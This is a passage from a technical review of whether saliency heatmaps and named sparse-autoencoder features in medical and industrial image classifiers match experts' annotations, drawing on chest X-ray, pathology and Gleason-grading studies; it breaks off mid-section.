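An inspector and a heatmap can disagree because they answer different questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, classify these questions in two ways. The *reference frame* is whether the question is about one label alone ("Why husky?") or compares it with an alternative ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The *granularity* is whether it concerns a specific label or a wider group ("Why dog?"). For a circuit board, the combinations could be:

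| | Specific label | Group of labels |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | Why a cracked joint? | Why a solder defect? |
| Compared with an alternative | Why a cracked joint and not a dull one? | Why a solder defect and not a damaged component? |

An inspector might outline the whole joint to justify the label "solder defect". They would mark only the thin line of the crack to explain why the joint is cracked and not merely dull, because both kinds of joint can have the same shape and colour. If the heatmap shows the evidence for the broad label and the inspector marks the evidence for the crack, the two will overlap little even if both are right. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues give the example of fur texture, which may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but doesn't explain why the animal is a dog and not a cat.

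An ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap explains one label on its own. Explaining why the network chose one label over another requires an adapted method and a different test. The usual deletion test tracks only one label's score, so it can't show whether the highlighted regions separated that label from its rival. One of the measures that Elisha, Cohen and colleagues propose tracks the difference between the two labels' probabilities instead. Suppose the network gives "cracked" 0.7 and "dull" 0.2. If removing the highlighted region changes these to 0.3 and 0.5, the region tipped the decision towards "cracked". If they change to 0.4 and 0.1, the region supported both labels, and "cracked" is still well ahead.

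They tested ten heatmap methods with this measure and three others for groups, and concluded that groups are easier to explain than specific labels. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for their rankings of the methods, because each type of question has its own formula and the scores may not be on the same scale.

The instructions to the experts have to match what the heatmap explains. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), one group of participants outlined the regions that were important for an image's true label, and another group did so for a rival label. This produced a separate reference for each label. An object detector also predicts the position of a box, so a D-RISE heatmap may include the rim of a joint. An inspector asked to mark only what shows that the joint is cracked would leave the rim out.

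## Do heatmaps mark what experts mark?

The clearest evidence so far comes from chest X-rays. In the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, heatmaps matched the first panel's markings much less closely than a second panel of radiologists did for most diseases. Chest X-ray tests from 2025 and 2026 found a similar gap. Some tests on other medical images gave much higher scores, but had no second panel to compare them with.

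### Seven heatmap methods and five radiologists

The CheXlocalize benchmark uses 668 X-rays of 500 patients from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten findings to make the reference, and a second panel of three outlined the same ten. The findings include diseases, an enlarged heart, and support devices such as pacemakers and catheters.

Saporta and colleagues first tried Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (a variant that weights each location separately) and Integrated Gradients on three convolutional networks. Grad-CAM on one of these networks, DenseNet121, generally matched the reference annotations best. They then tested four more methods on DenseNet121 alone, including layer-wise relevance propagation and Occlusion, which covers one square of the image at a time. All seven methods did significantly worse than the second panel.

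The table shows how far Grad-CAM's overlap (IoU) and hit rate were above or below the second panel's:

| Finding | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 24.0% below | 29.4% below |
| Lung lesion | 76.2% below | 65.9% below |
| Consolidation | 128.1% above | no significant advantage |

Grad-CAM's IoU was significantly lower than the radiologist panel's for five findings and significantly higher for two, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Where Grad-CAM scored 128.1% above the panel, the panel's IoU was less than half of Grad-CAM's, so the two groups of radiologists must have drawn very different outlines. Saporta and colleagues point out that radiologists use discretion in drawing the boundary of a disease, and that some findings are hard to tell apart without information about the patient. The panel's best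 average IoU was only 0.720, for an enlarged heart. Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the panel on any finding in hit rate, which requires only one well-placed point.

A network can recognise a finding very well and still produce a poor heatmap for it. DenseNet121 had an AUROC of 0.969 for support devices, meaning it scored an X-ray with a device higher than one without in about 97% of pairs. But its heatmaps for devices had an average IoU of 0.163, and their hottest point lay on a device in only 35.5% of cases.

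Heatmaps were worst for small, elongated or irregular findings. Saporta and colleagues rescaled each property of a finding from 0 to 1 and estimated its effect on IoU. Going from the smallest to the largest example raised IoU by 0.566. Going from the most compact to the most elongated lowered it by 0.425, and going from the most to the least rectangular lowered it by 0.256. They estimated each effect separately, so some may overlap. For example, elongated findings may also tend to be small, as a hairline crack in a solder joint would be.

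They suspect that the coarse grid is partly responsible. Enlarging a heatmap of 14 × 14 cells to fit an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide makes each cell about 143 pixels wide. A radiologist who looked through the heatmaps found that they often covered too large an area, did not follow anatomical boundaries, and merged separate patches of disease into one.

Heatmaps also matched the reference better when the network was more confident. The correlation between the network's probability for a finding and the heatmap's IoU was 0.285 across all findings and 0.690 for fluid around the lungs. This correlation is partly due to the scoring, because the analysis blanked out a heatmap if the probability was below a cut-off, and a blank heatmap can't overlap with anything. The analysis didn't do this for hit rate, which correlated positively with probability for only four of the ten findings.

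### The network, the heatmap or the comparison?

As with the circuit board, a poor match doesn't show whether the network or the heatmap is wrong. Saporta and colleagues describe a "nightmare scenario" in which a bad heatmap causes people to reject a good network, and they conclude that nobody should rely on heatmaps to judge whether a network uses the right part of the image.

All seven methods explained the same network, DenseNet121, so the differences between their scores came from the methods and the way they were scored, not from the network. It is still unclear how much of Grad-CAM's shortfall was due to the network, and finding out requires tests that change the network or the image.

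The comparison can also be misleading. Radiologists outlined entire catheters and tubes, but a network may need only a short piece of a tube to recognise it. A heatmap that correctly marked only that piece would have a low IoU. A catheter is also much thinner than a grid cell, so the hottest point can fall in the right cell and still miss the catheter.

The score also depends on the form of the reference. Suppose an inspector outlines a burn mark of 20 × 20 pixels, and the heatmap highlights only a rim two pixels wide, just inside the outline. The rim contains 144 of the 400 pixels, so the IoU is 0.36. If the reference were the rim, the same heatmap would score 1. The Integrated Gradients maps of retinal lesions showed that this can happen in practice. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) derived four references from each outline (the region, its boundary,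 a box and a point) and combined them with five families of measures, with and without a cut-off. They found that agreement depends on these choices and can't serve as a fixed measure of an explanation's quality.

Filled outlines put methods that score single pixels at a disadvantage, because scattered dots don't fill a region. Saporta and colleagues therefore blurred the Integrated Gradients maps before measuring overlap. A factory that compares Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients needs to decide whether to blur the maps too, since this may affect which method scores higher.

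### Chest X-rays again, with a vision transformer

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) reused the radiologists' marks from CheXlocalize. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on X-rays from a different hospital and made Grad-CAM heatmaps for both. On 520 findings, the hit rate was 0.888 for the radiologists, 0.575 for the DenseNet and 0.381 for the transformer. The DenseNet's hit rate was 35% below the radiologists', compared with an average of 29.4% in 2022. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the networks had different training data and the tests covered different sets of findings, but the gap has not closed.

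The transformer's lower score is harder to interpret. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, and Chapagai and colleagues consider it a weak method for their transformer. They compared it with LIME, which hides random combinations of image pieces and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, and SHAP, which divides the score among the pixels using a rule from game theory. For each method, they measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest. On the transformer, these measurements correlated moderately between LIME and SHAP (0.51 to 0.62), but only weakly between Grad-CAM and either of them (0.08 to 0.22). Chapagai and colleagues didn't try any method designed for transformers, such as Attention Rollout. Their result is therefore a reason not to use Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, but it isn't evidence that transformers rely on the wrong parts of the image.

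They also tested both networks with radiologists' marks from two other sources:

| X-rays | Annotated findings | DenseNet-121 hit rate | ViT-B/16 hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, US (training hospital) | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 |
| Stanford, US | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 |
| two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 |

Hit rates were higher at Stanford than at NIH or in Hanoi, even though the Stanford radiologists drew outlines. The other two sets use boxes, which are usually easier to hit because they include some of the surroundings. One reason may be that the three sets contain different findings. The DenseNet's heatmaps hit 96% of enlarged hearts at NIH but only 5% of cases of thickened lung lining (pleural thickening) in Hanoi. A hospital interested in one disease therefore can't learn much from an average over all findings.

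At Stanford, the DenseNet's hit rate rose from 0.541 to 0.687 for findings it had detected. This fits the link Saporta and colleagues reported between confidence and heatmap quality. But the transformer's hit rate for detected findings fell from 0.368 to 0.151, so the link may not hold for other networks.

### Higher scores on tissue and scans

Da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, compared heatmaps with annotations of tumour tissue on 2,847 small image patches. With the most accurate of three networks, the average IoU was:

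| Method | IoU |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 |
| LIME (average of three ways to divide the image) | 0.49 |
| SHAP | 0.46 |
| LIME with square pieces | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 |

The methods ranked in the same order at every cut-off da Silva tried. Grad-CAM came last here, although it had been best on chest X-rays, so a ranking from one kind of image may not hold for another. Grad-CAM++ agreed most closely with the pathologists, but SHAP best identified what the network used, as measured by a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels.

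These scores look better than many of those for chest X-rays, but the task was different. Each patch is only 96 pixels wide, so a tumour can fill much of it, and large regions are easier to match. Da Silva also left out patches that the network had misclassified and heatmaps that highlighted less than 5% of the patch. But the labels refer only to the central 32 × 32 pixels. If a tumour filled an entire patch, a heatmap that correctly highlighted only the centre would have an IoU of 1,024/9,216 ≈ 0.11. It is hard to know whether 0.52 is good without a second panel of pathologists.

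Da Silva concludes that better classifiers systematically produce better heatmaps, because accuracy and IoU had a correlation of 0.81 across 15 combinations of networks and methods. But these combinations include only three networks, with AUROCs from 0.968 to 0.987, which are too few to establish a general rule. The support devices in the X-ray benchmark are also a clear exception.

The highest scores come from scans. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 images, measured against radiologists' outlines. The few misses were mostly faint nodules or nodules smaller than 3 mm. That average IoU equals the second panel's best result for any finding in the X-ray benchmark. Because Grad-CAM is coarse, it would be very hard to reach that average unless most of the lesions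 were large compared with a grid cell.

*A novel hybrid transformer-based framework (H-ConvNeXt–Swin) to classify brain tumors using MRI* reports an overlap with radiologists' annotations of 85.7% for Grad-CAM, 49.4% for saliency maps and 34.6% for Integrated Gradients. The paper describes its heatmaps as qualitative visualisations, not definitive evidence of where the tumour is. These two studies show that a close match is possible on some images, but they don't overturn the results for chest X-rays, where findings are often diffuse and a second panel provided an upper benchmark.

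Whole slides of tissue are much larger than da Silva's patches, and quantitative tests on them are rare. According to *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026), pathologists almost always just look at a model's attention map and judge whether it highlights familiar structures. The paper proposes comparing the map with measurements of gene activity at each location, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. In *The Next Layer* (2025), pathologists first marked seven types of tissue, such as tumour, blood vessels and dead tissue, on 300 lung cancer slides, so that a program could calculate how much attention each type received.

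Experts' ratings agree only moderately with overlap scores. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated heatmaps from an image-generating model on a five-point scale, without seeing the reference boxes. Their ratings correlated with IoU, the overlap score, at 0.46 and 0.43. They correlated more strongly, at 0.60 and 0.54, with a measure of how much the heatmap's values inside the box stand out from those outside.

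In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), a radiologist assessed explanations for 60 chest X-rays and found that existing methods, including Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, often missed key diagnostic features. This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks because it rests on one expert's opinion and the method that came out best was the paper's own.

### FIX: does the explanation use the expert's units?

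A heatmap consists of pixels or grid cells rather than the units experts think in, such as organs for a surgeon. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether automatic methods can divide data into those expert units. How the data is divided affects the separate question of whether a heatmap highlights the right unit. LIME, for example, scores whole pieces of an image, so it can't single out the gallbladder if its pieces cut across the gallbladder's edge.

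FIX covers six data sets, and experts helped to define what counts as a good unit in each. For images of gallbladder surgery, surgeons had outlined the liver, the gallbladder and the triangular area between the two organs that surgeons check before cutting. For chest X-rays, the units are 14 anatomical structures, such as the heart and the left collarbone. No available data set had both disease labels and outlines of these structures, so a segmentation model drew the outlines.

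The other four data sets have no outlines, and a formula takes their place:

- **Maps of matter in the universe:** cosmologists look for voids and clusters.
- **Light from exploding stars:** a good unit is a stretch of time in which the brightness at one wavelength follows a straight line.
- **Politeness in conversations:** the words in a unit should be close in meaning to a category from psychologists' word lists, such as apologies.
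- **Emotion in online comments:** the words should fit a psychological model that arranges emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are.

For outlined images, each piece's score is its IoU with the expert region it matches best. Each pixel's score is the average score of the pieces that contain it, and the FIXScore is the average over all pixels. Suppose a 100-pixel image consists of a 60-pixel liver and a 40-pixel gallbladder. A method that doesn't divide the image has a single piece, whose IoU with the liver is 60/100, so its FIXScore is 0.6. A method that finds the gallbladder perfectly but cuts the liver into three equal parts also gets about 0.6, because the gallbladder's pixels score 1 and the liver's score 20/60 (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.6).

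This helps to explain the results for the three image data sets:

| Way of dividing the image | Surgery | Chest X-ray | Matter maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| random pixels | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| square patches | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Quickshift (merges similar neighbouring pixels) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| SAM (a general segmentation model) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
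| CRAFT (finds concepts in a network) | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

None of the methods beat the undivided image for surgery, including three that are not in the table. The best score for chest X-rays was only 0.34. For the matter maps, random pixels scored almost as well as the best method, so the formula hardly distinguishes good units from bad ones. In the text tasks, single words scored higher than the whole text for politeness (0.69 compared with 0.61) but much lower for emotion (0.58 compared with 0.96).

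Jin, Havaldar and colleagues conclude that current methods are poorly aligned with expert knowledge. This is convincing for the surgical images, because surgeons drew the reference, but the chest X-ray result partly measures agreement between two programs. Most of the methods also divide the image without using the classifier being explained, so a low score is not evidence that the classifier ignores the organs.

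### Who can recognise an image from the marked region?

Two regions can differ in shape and still contain the same information, so Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, tested what people and a network could recognise from each region. They used 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields), and blacked out all but the most important 5% of each photograph. They chose this 5% in four ways: from the eye movements of 25 people who had classified the photographs, from regions the same people had drawn, with Grad-CAM, and with XRAI, which combines Integrated Gradients with image segmentation.

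In the harder of two experiments, 24 new participants saw a label such as "lighthouse" and then a region, and decided whether they matched. The wrong label was always the similar one, here "windmill", and guessing would give 50% errors. Müller and colleagues also gave the regions to the network that Grad-CAM and XRAI had explained, and counted how often the right label was among its top five out of 365:

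| Region from | People's errors: objects | People's errors: indoor | People's errors: landscapes | Network correct: objects | Network correct: landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% | 5% |
| drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% | 0% |

People generally did best with regions that other people had chosen, but Grad-CAM's regions were just as good for indoor scenes. Grad-CAM tended to highlight the dishes on a dining table, while XRAI highlighted chair seats, table legs or windows, which could belong to many rooms. For objects, Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse and hid the more distinctive top. The better heatmap method therefore depended on the type of image, though both explained the same decisions of the same network. The pattern was similar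 when 32 participants rated how well the regions depicted their labels.

The network recognised 80% of the objects from the drawn regions but only 30% from the regions that Grad-CAM marked as most important to it. Grad-CAM may have failed to find what the network needed, but blacking out 95% of a photograph also creates a very unusual image, and the network recognised no indoor scenes from any of the regions. Each percentage in the last two columns comes from only 20 photographs.

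The network did much worse with regions taken from eye movements than with drawn regions, although the two overlapped considerably and people did about equally well with both. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the scattered blobs that eye movements produce. A study that uses experts' marks as its reference should therefore report how it collected them. The participants were lay people looking at everyday scenes, and radiologists or inspectors might choose more specific regions.

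### Factories and object detectors

Outside medicine, few studies compare heatmaps with experts' marks. Jia and colleagues note that papers on industrial inspection overwhelmingly show heatmaps that seem to highlight the right region, without testing them quantitatively. MVTec AD, a public collection of 5,354 photographs of industrial products and materials, provides some of the data for such a test, including pixel-level outlines of defects. Inspectors could outline the same defects again, and their agreement with the existing outlines would give a ceiling for how well heatmaps could be expected to match them.

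Object detectors have an additional problem, because the reference that comes with their images is usually a box. A box shows where the object is but not which parts of the image justify the label. Those parts can lie outside the box, like the ski poles that helped a detector find skis. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) instead recorded people's eye movements while they looked for vehicles in driving scenes, and compared these with heatmaps for detectors. Eye movements show where people look during the task, but people don't necessarily base their decision on everything they look at.

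*Det-LIME* (2026) adapts LIME to explain one detected animal at a time, which is closer to specialist work. For correctly detected harbour seals, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the animal or its immediate edge. In one image, the detector had mistaken black ice for a seal, and the heatmap showed which parts of the image had most influenced the mistake. A marine biologist could use such a heatmap to look for a cause, but these individual examples don't measure how well the heatmaps match biologists' marks.

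## Do the concept names given to network parts hold up?

People can check a feature's name, such as "cracked solder joint", on new images. If the name is right, the feature should be active where there are cracks and inactive elsewhere. If the feature also matters to the network, removing it should change the labels the network gives to boards with cracked joints. Studies that run both checks against experts' annotations are rare, and the most thorough one so far concerns prostate cancer.

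### Naming features from pathologists' outlines

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape and arrangement of its glands. They assign each tumour region Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5, where 5 is the most abnormal, and combine the patterns in a biopsy into a Grade Group from 1 to 5. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, built a system that grades biopsies from the features of a sparse autoencoder, and gave some of these features the names of structures that pathologists look for. It works in four steps:

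1. A large pathology model called UNI2-h turns each square of tissue, 32 micrometres wide, into 1,536 numbers.
2. A sparse autoencoder trained on 4,048 biopsy slides rewrites these numbers as 2,048 features, of which about 48 are active at a time.
3. An alignment step links some of the features to structures that pathologists have outlined.
4. Five grading networks read all 2,048 features and predict the Gleason pattern at each location, and the system averages their predictions.

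The alignment uses 812 cores, which are small round tissue samples. Three pathologists had outlined nine kinds of structure on each core. For each structure, an extra layer learns to predict what fraction of the pathologists marked it at each location. If two of them outlined a cribriform gland (one with sieve-like holes), the target there is 2/3, so the training data preserves their disagreement. The layer has a gate for every feature, and a penalty on open gates pushes it to use as few features as possible. A feature gets a structure's name if its gate for that structure is above 0.5 after training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

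Three of the nine structures were too rare to model. The other six share 69 named features, some of which have more than one name. The remaining 1,979 features have no name.

No pathologist looked at the features or suggested names for them. The autoencoder also continues to train during alignment, so the features change to fit the names. In the aircraft study, by contrast, Sharma took the features as they were and examined the patches that activated them most. A factory that copied the Gleason method would ask its inspectors to outline cracks and burn marks on several hundred boards. A program would then name the features, but it could only use names for things the inspectors had outlined.

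### Do the names fit new tissue?

To locate a structure, the system adds up the scaled activations of that structure's features at each location. Zafeiriou and colleagues compared the resulting maps with locations that at least two of three pathologists had marked, and always used an alignment that had never seen that panel's outlines. The AUROC is the chance that a marked location scores higher than an unmarked one:

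| Structure | Gleason pattern | Named features | AUROC | Features that fit this name best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| well-formed glands | 3 | 16 | 0.921 | 16 |
| cribriform glands | 4 | 24 | 0.899 | 20 |
| poorly formed and fused glands | 4 | 17 | 0.759 | 10 |
| cords of tumour cells | 5 | 15 | 0.949 | 14 |
| solid groups of tumour cells | 5 | 12 | 0.943 | 3 |
| comedonecrosis (dead tissue within the tumour) | 5 | 5 | 0.719 | 1 |

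The last column is based on lift, which is how often pathologists marked a structure where a feature was active, divided by how often they marked it overall. If they marked cords in 10% of all tissue but in 50% of the tissue where a feature was active, the feature's lift for cords would be 5. The name that best fits a feature is the structure for which its lift is highest.

The map for solid groups is very accurate, but nine of its twelve features fit another name better. Cords, solid groups and comedonecrosis often occur together in the pathologists' outlines, so their feature sets overlap a lot. The map can locate solid groups because they tend to be near cords, but calling a single feature "solid group" would often mislead a reader.

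The names also have to work on images from elsewhere. The cribriform map reached an AUROC of 0.849 on biopsy patches from another hospital. No part of the system had used that hospital's cribriform labels. This figure includes many easy comparisons, because cribriform glands are a form of pattern 4 and some patches contain no pattern 4. Among patches with pattern 4, the AUROC was 0.789. The 95% interval is wide (0.629 to 0.963), partly because the test set has only 21 patients. A separate network trained on the same outlines scored 0.822 on all patches and 0.746 on those with pattern 4, so there is no sign that reading the named features directly reduces accuracy.

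For pattern 5, the system takes the highest value among the three relevant maps at each location. On 101 new cores, the combined map's AUROC ranged from 0.846 to 0.919, depending on which of six pathologists provided the reference. The grading network's predictions of pattern 5 scored only 0.670 to 0.896 on the same cores. The map had an advantage because the alignment used cores, while the grading network learned only from biopsies. Still, the result shows that a feature can match the concept it is named after even if the network doesn't make full use of it.

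### Removing the named features

To find out whether the grades depend on the named features, Zafeiriou and colleagues set their activations to zero and left the grading network unchanged. They then counted how many locations the network still assigned to each pattern. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each with the same number of features as the named set and active about as often:

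| Pattern | Features removed | Change on all 506 slides | Change on 100 slides | Random sets on the same 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

For each pattern, the named set caused the largest drop of all 21 sets. An ordinary set would rank first by chance only one time in 21, and the gap between the named and random sets is much larger than you could tell from the ranking alone.

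The random sets aren't a perfect control. The named features make up 3.4% of all features but account for a median of 42% of the total activation in tumour tissue. The random sets were matched to the named ones on how often they were active, but not on how strongly, so removing them may have taken away much less of the network's input. Still, loss of input can't easily explain why the network assigned 52% more locations to pattern 4 and 19% more to pattern 5 when the features for well-formed glands were removed. The network had apparently lost the evidence for the milder pattern and switched to the more severe ones.

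Removing the five comedonecrosis features cut the number of pattern 5 predictions by 65%, although "comedonecrosis" is the best-fitting name for only one of them. The removal test shows whether a feature matters but doesn't check its name, so a named feature also needs to pass the detection test, which does.

Removing either named set alone eliminated about a third of the pattern 4 predictions, and removing both eliminated about half. Zafeiriou and colleagues think some of the network's evidence lies in unnamed features. The glomeruloid gland, a pattern 4 structure, was among the structures too rare to get their own set. An explanation that mentioned only named features would therefore leave out much of what the network uses to recognise pattern 4.

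### What raters would have missed

In a rating study, pathologists would look at the patches that activate a feature most and say whether a name such as "cribriform" describes them. This might have shown that "comedonecrosis" fits poorly. But it couldn't have shown that half of the pattern 4 predictions don't depend on the named features, because raters judge only the features they are shown. The detection test also covers all the tissue in each image, including places where a feature should have been active and wasn't.

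However, ratings also have an advantage, because a pathologist looking through the 1,979 unnamed features might recognise a structure that nobody had outlined.

The Gleason results are also easier to interpret than those for an ordinary classifier would be, because the grading network takes the features directly as input. An autoencoder added to a finished classifier would lose some of the information that the classifier uses. The names don't explain how UNI2-h produced the activations.

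The system is realistic enough for the results to matter. On slides from one scanner, its kappa with three pathologists was between 0.75 and 0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between the pathologists. On another scanner, its kappa with two of them fell to 0.66 and 0.63. All the data came from existing public collections, and no pathologist has yet graded biopsies with the help of the maps, which Zafeiriou and colleagues propose as a next step.

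### Scanner features and breast lesions

Features can also get names from how the images were made. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years, without relying on traces of the scanner. They had two scans of each of 8,141 tissue samples, made under different conditions. They trained a simple classifier on 3,840 sparse features to tell the two kinds of scan apart, and labelled the features with the largest positive weights as scanner-specific. A factory could look for lot-number features in the same way, by training a classifier to predict the lot.

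Witte and colleagues removed these features and trained a new classifier to predict relapse. With 256 features removed, the AUROC on the two familiar kinds of scan was 0.696, compared with 0.684 for a classifier that used the original activations. On four unfamiliar kinds, the best result was 0.622, compared with 0.614. Both gains are small, and the second required removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features, too many for all of them to be mere traces of a scanner. Some of the highest-ranked features were active on the same tissue in both scans, which suggests that they respond to tissue whose appearance changes with the scanner.

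The relapse classifier was trained after these features were removed, so its scores show how well it performs without them but not whether an earlier classifier depended on them. Witte and colleagues leave pathologists' evaluation of a small set of the most informative features to future work.

Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, did test an existing classifier, Mammo-CLIP, which can detect masses and suspicious calcifications (calcium deposits) in mammograms. He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features and ranked the features for each label by their average activation. Keeping only about the top ten nearly restored the classifier's accuracy in several cases, and removing more than ten caused a sharp drop. He didn't compare this with removing random features, so the drop shows that the features matter but not that they match their labels.

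Comparison with radiologists' boxes gives reason to doubt the names. Nakka drew boxes around the areas where each feature was most active and counted a match if the IoU with a radiologist's box was at least 0.25, a lenient standard. Average precision, which is 1 for perfect detection, ranged from 0 to 0.316 for the ten top "mass" features and from 0.005 to 0.278 for the top calcification features. One of the top calcification features was active on the background, whether or not the mammogram contained a calcification. A ranking by average activation favours such features because they are active in almost every image.

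Nakka's example images also give a different impression from the scores. In the calcification example, seven of the ten features are strongly active inside the radiologist's box, while he describes the match for masses as weak. But the average score over the ten features is higher for masses (0.17) than for calcifications (0.11).

### Features that change with the random seed

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers set by a value called the seed. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn different features. One run might produce a single feature for cracks, while another produces separate features for hairline and wide cracks. If a factory retrained its autoencoder with a different seed, "feature 212 means cracked solder joint" could stop being true even though the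 classifier hadn't changed. Zafeiriou and colleagues also cite Leask and colleagues, who argue that sparse features need not be a complete set of building blocks, or the only correct one.

In the Gleason study, Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the alignment seven times, including three times with newly trained autoencoders. The AUROC varied by less than 0.01 for five of the six maps, but ranged from 0.719 to 0.860 for comedonecrosis. The team concludes that the named structures don't depend on one particular set of features.

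This result is encouraging, but it applies to the maps and not to single features. Each run used the same kind of outlines to pull features towards the same six names, so the result doesn't show that features named after training would be equally stable. Two maps with the same AUROC can also make different mistakes. The removal experiments used only one of the alignments, so it is unclear how much the reductions of 49% to 98% would vary between alignments. A factory that used this method should keep its inspectors' outlines so that it can rename and retest the features whenever it retrains the autoencoder.

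### What lay people can read from single units

Expert annotations are scarce, so the largest tests of whether people can understand units have used lay people and everyday photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested whether larger networks have units that are easier to understand. This seemed plausible because a network with more units has less need to use one unit for several concepts.

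The study compared nine classifiers, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network. For each unit, about 30 participants used example images to predict which of two new images activated it more.

Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rate hardly differed across the nine networks, even though their accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%. No network had units that were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse. Artificial images, which a program generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped participants less than real photographs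 did.

The 80% depends on an easy version of the task, where the two new images are among those that activate the unit most and least in the whole data set. The researchers repeated the test on two networks, using slightly less extreme images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Performance dropped sharply, and with artificial images as the explanation, it was close to guessing. An inspector who names a unit after its top images might therefore be right that the nine strongest examples show cracks and still be unable to predict how the unit responds to an ordinary board.

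The study cost at least $12,000, so its successor, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the participants with a program. The program uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Suppose one new image has an average similarity of 0.7 to the strongly activating examples and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while the other has 0.4 and 0.5. The first difference is 0.4 and the second is −0.1, so the program chooses the first image. It assigns a higher probability to its choice when the gap between the differences is larger. A unit's score is the average probability of the correct choice over 20 such tasks.

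The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores for whole networks and 0.80 for single units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure would reach about 0.82 for single units, because each unit had only about 30 human answers. They also tested the score's predictions with 236 new participants, using the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from each of two networks. As predicted, people found the high-scoring units easiest and the low-scoring units hardest.

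They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Paying participants to do this would have cost over a billion dollars. More accurate networks tended to have units that were harder to understand, which suggests that the problem will persist as classifiers improve.

The automatic score replaces a lay person who compares pictures, and it doesn't produce or check concept names. It may also work less well on specialised images. For example, a model of ordinary human perception may rate cracked and dull solder joints as almost identical, although an inspector can tell them apart.

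### Can a model stand in for the expert?

Models that process both images and text can propose and judge names for features. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used MedGemma, a medical model from Google, for both tasks. They trained autoencoders on the activations that 909,873 CT and MRI images produced in two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3.

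For each image model, they selected the 100 features whose top images had the most consistent anatomy. MedGemma wrote a description of each feature from five images and information such as the type of scan, the organs shown and the patient's age. In a separate run, MedGemma saw the same five images and ranked five descriptions, one written for that feature and four for other features. It put the correct description first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features. Random guessing would average 20 of 100.

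This test measures whether a description fits those five images better than four random alternatives do, which can be an easy test to pass. If the images show an abdomen, "CT of the abdomen" is bound to fit better than "MRI of the knee", even if the feature responds to the edge of the liver. The test also doesn't check whether the feature is active on new images that fit the description.

Wesp and colleagues argue that MedGemma can't recognise its own answer, because it names features and judges the names in separate runs with different instructions. However, the model may make the same mistake twice. If it mistakes the spleen for the stomach when naming a feature, it will probably do so again when judging the name. A radiologist would notice the error. The scans also show only normal anatomy, so the study doesn't test names for diseases. Wesp and colleagues call their evidence "proxy-based"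 and describe expert evaluation as a key next step.

A stricter test gave much worse results. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. The language model GPT-4o named each feature from 50 examples, then used that name to predict whether the feature would be active in up to 200 new examples. The score, F1, is high only if GPT-4o identifies most of the active examples and raises few false alarms.

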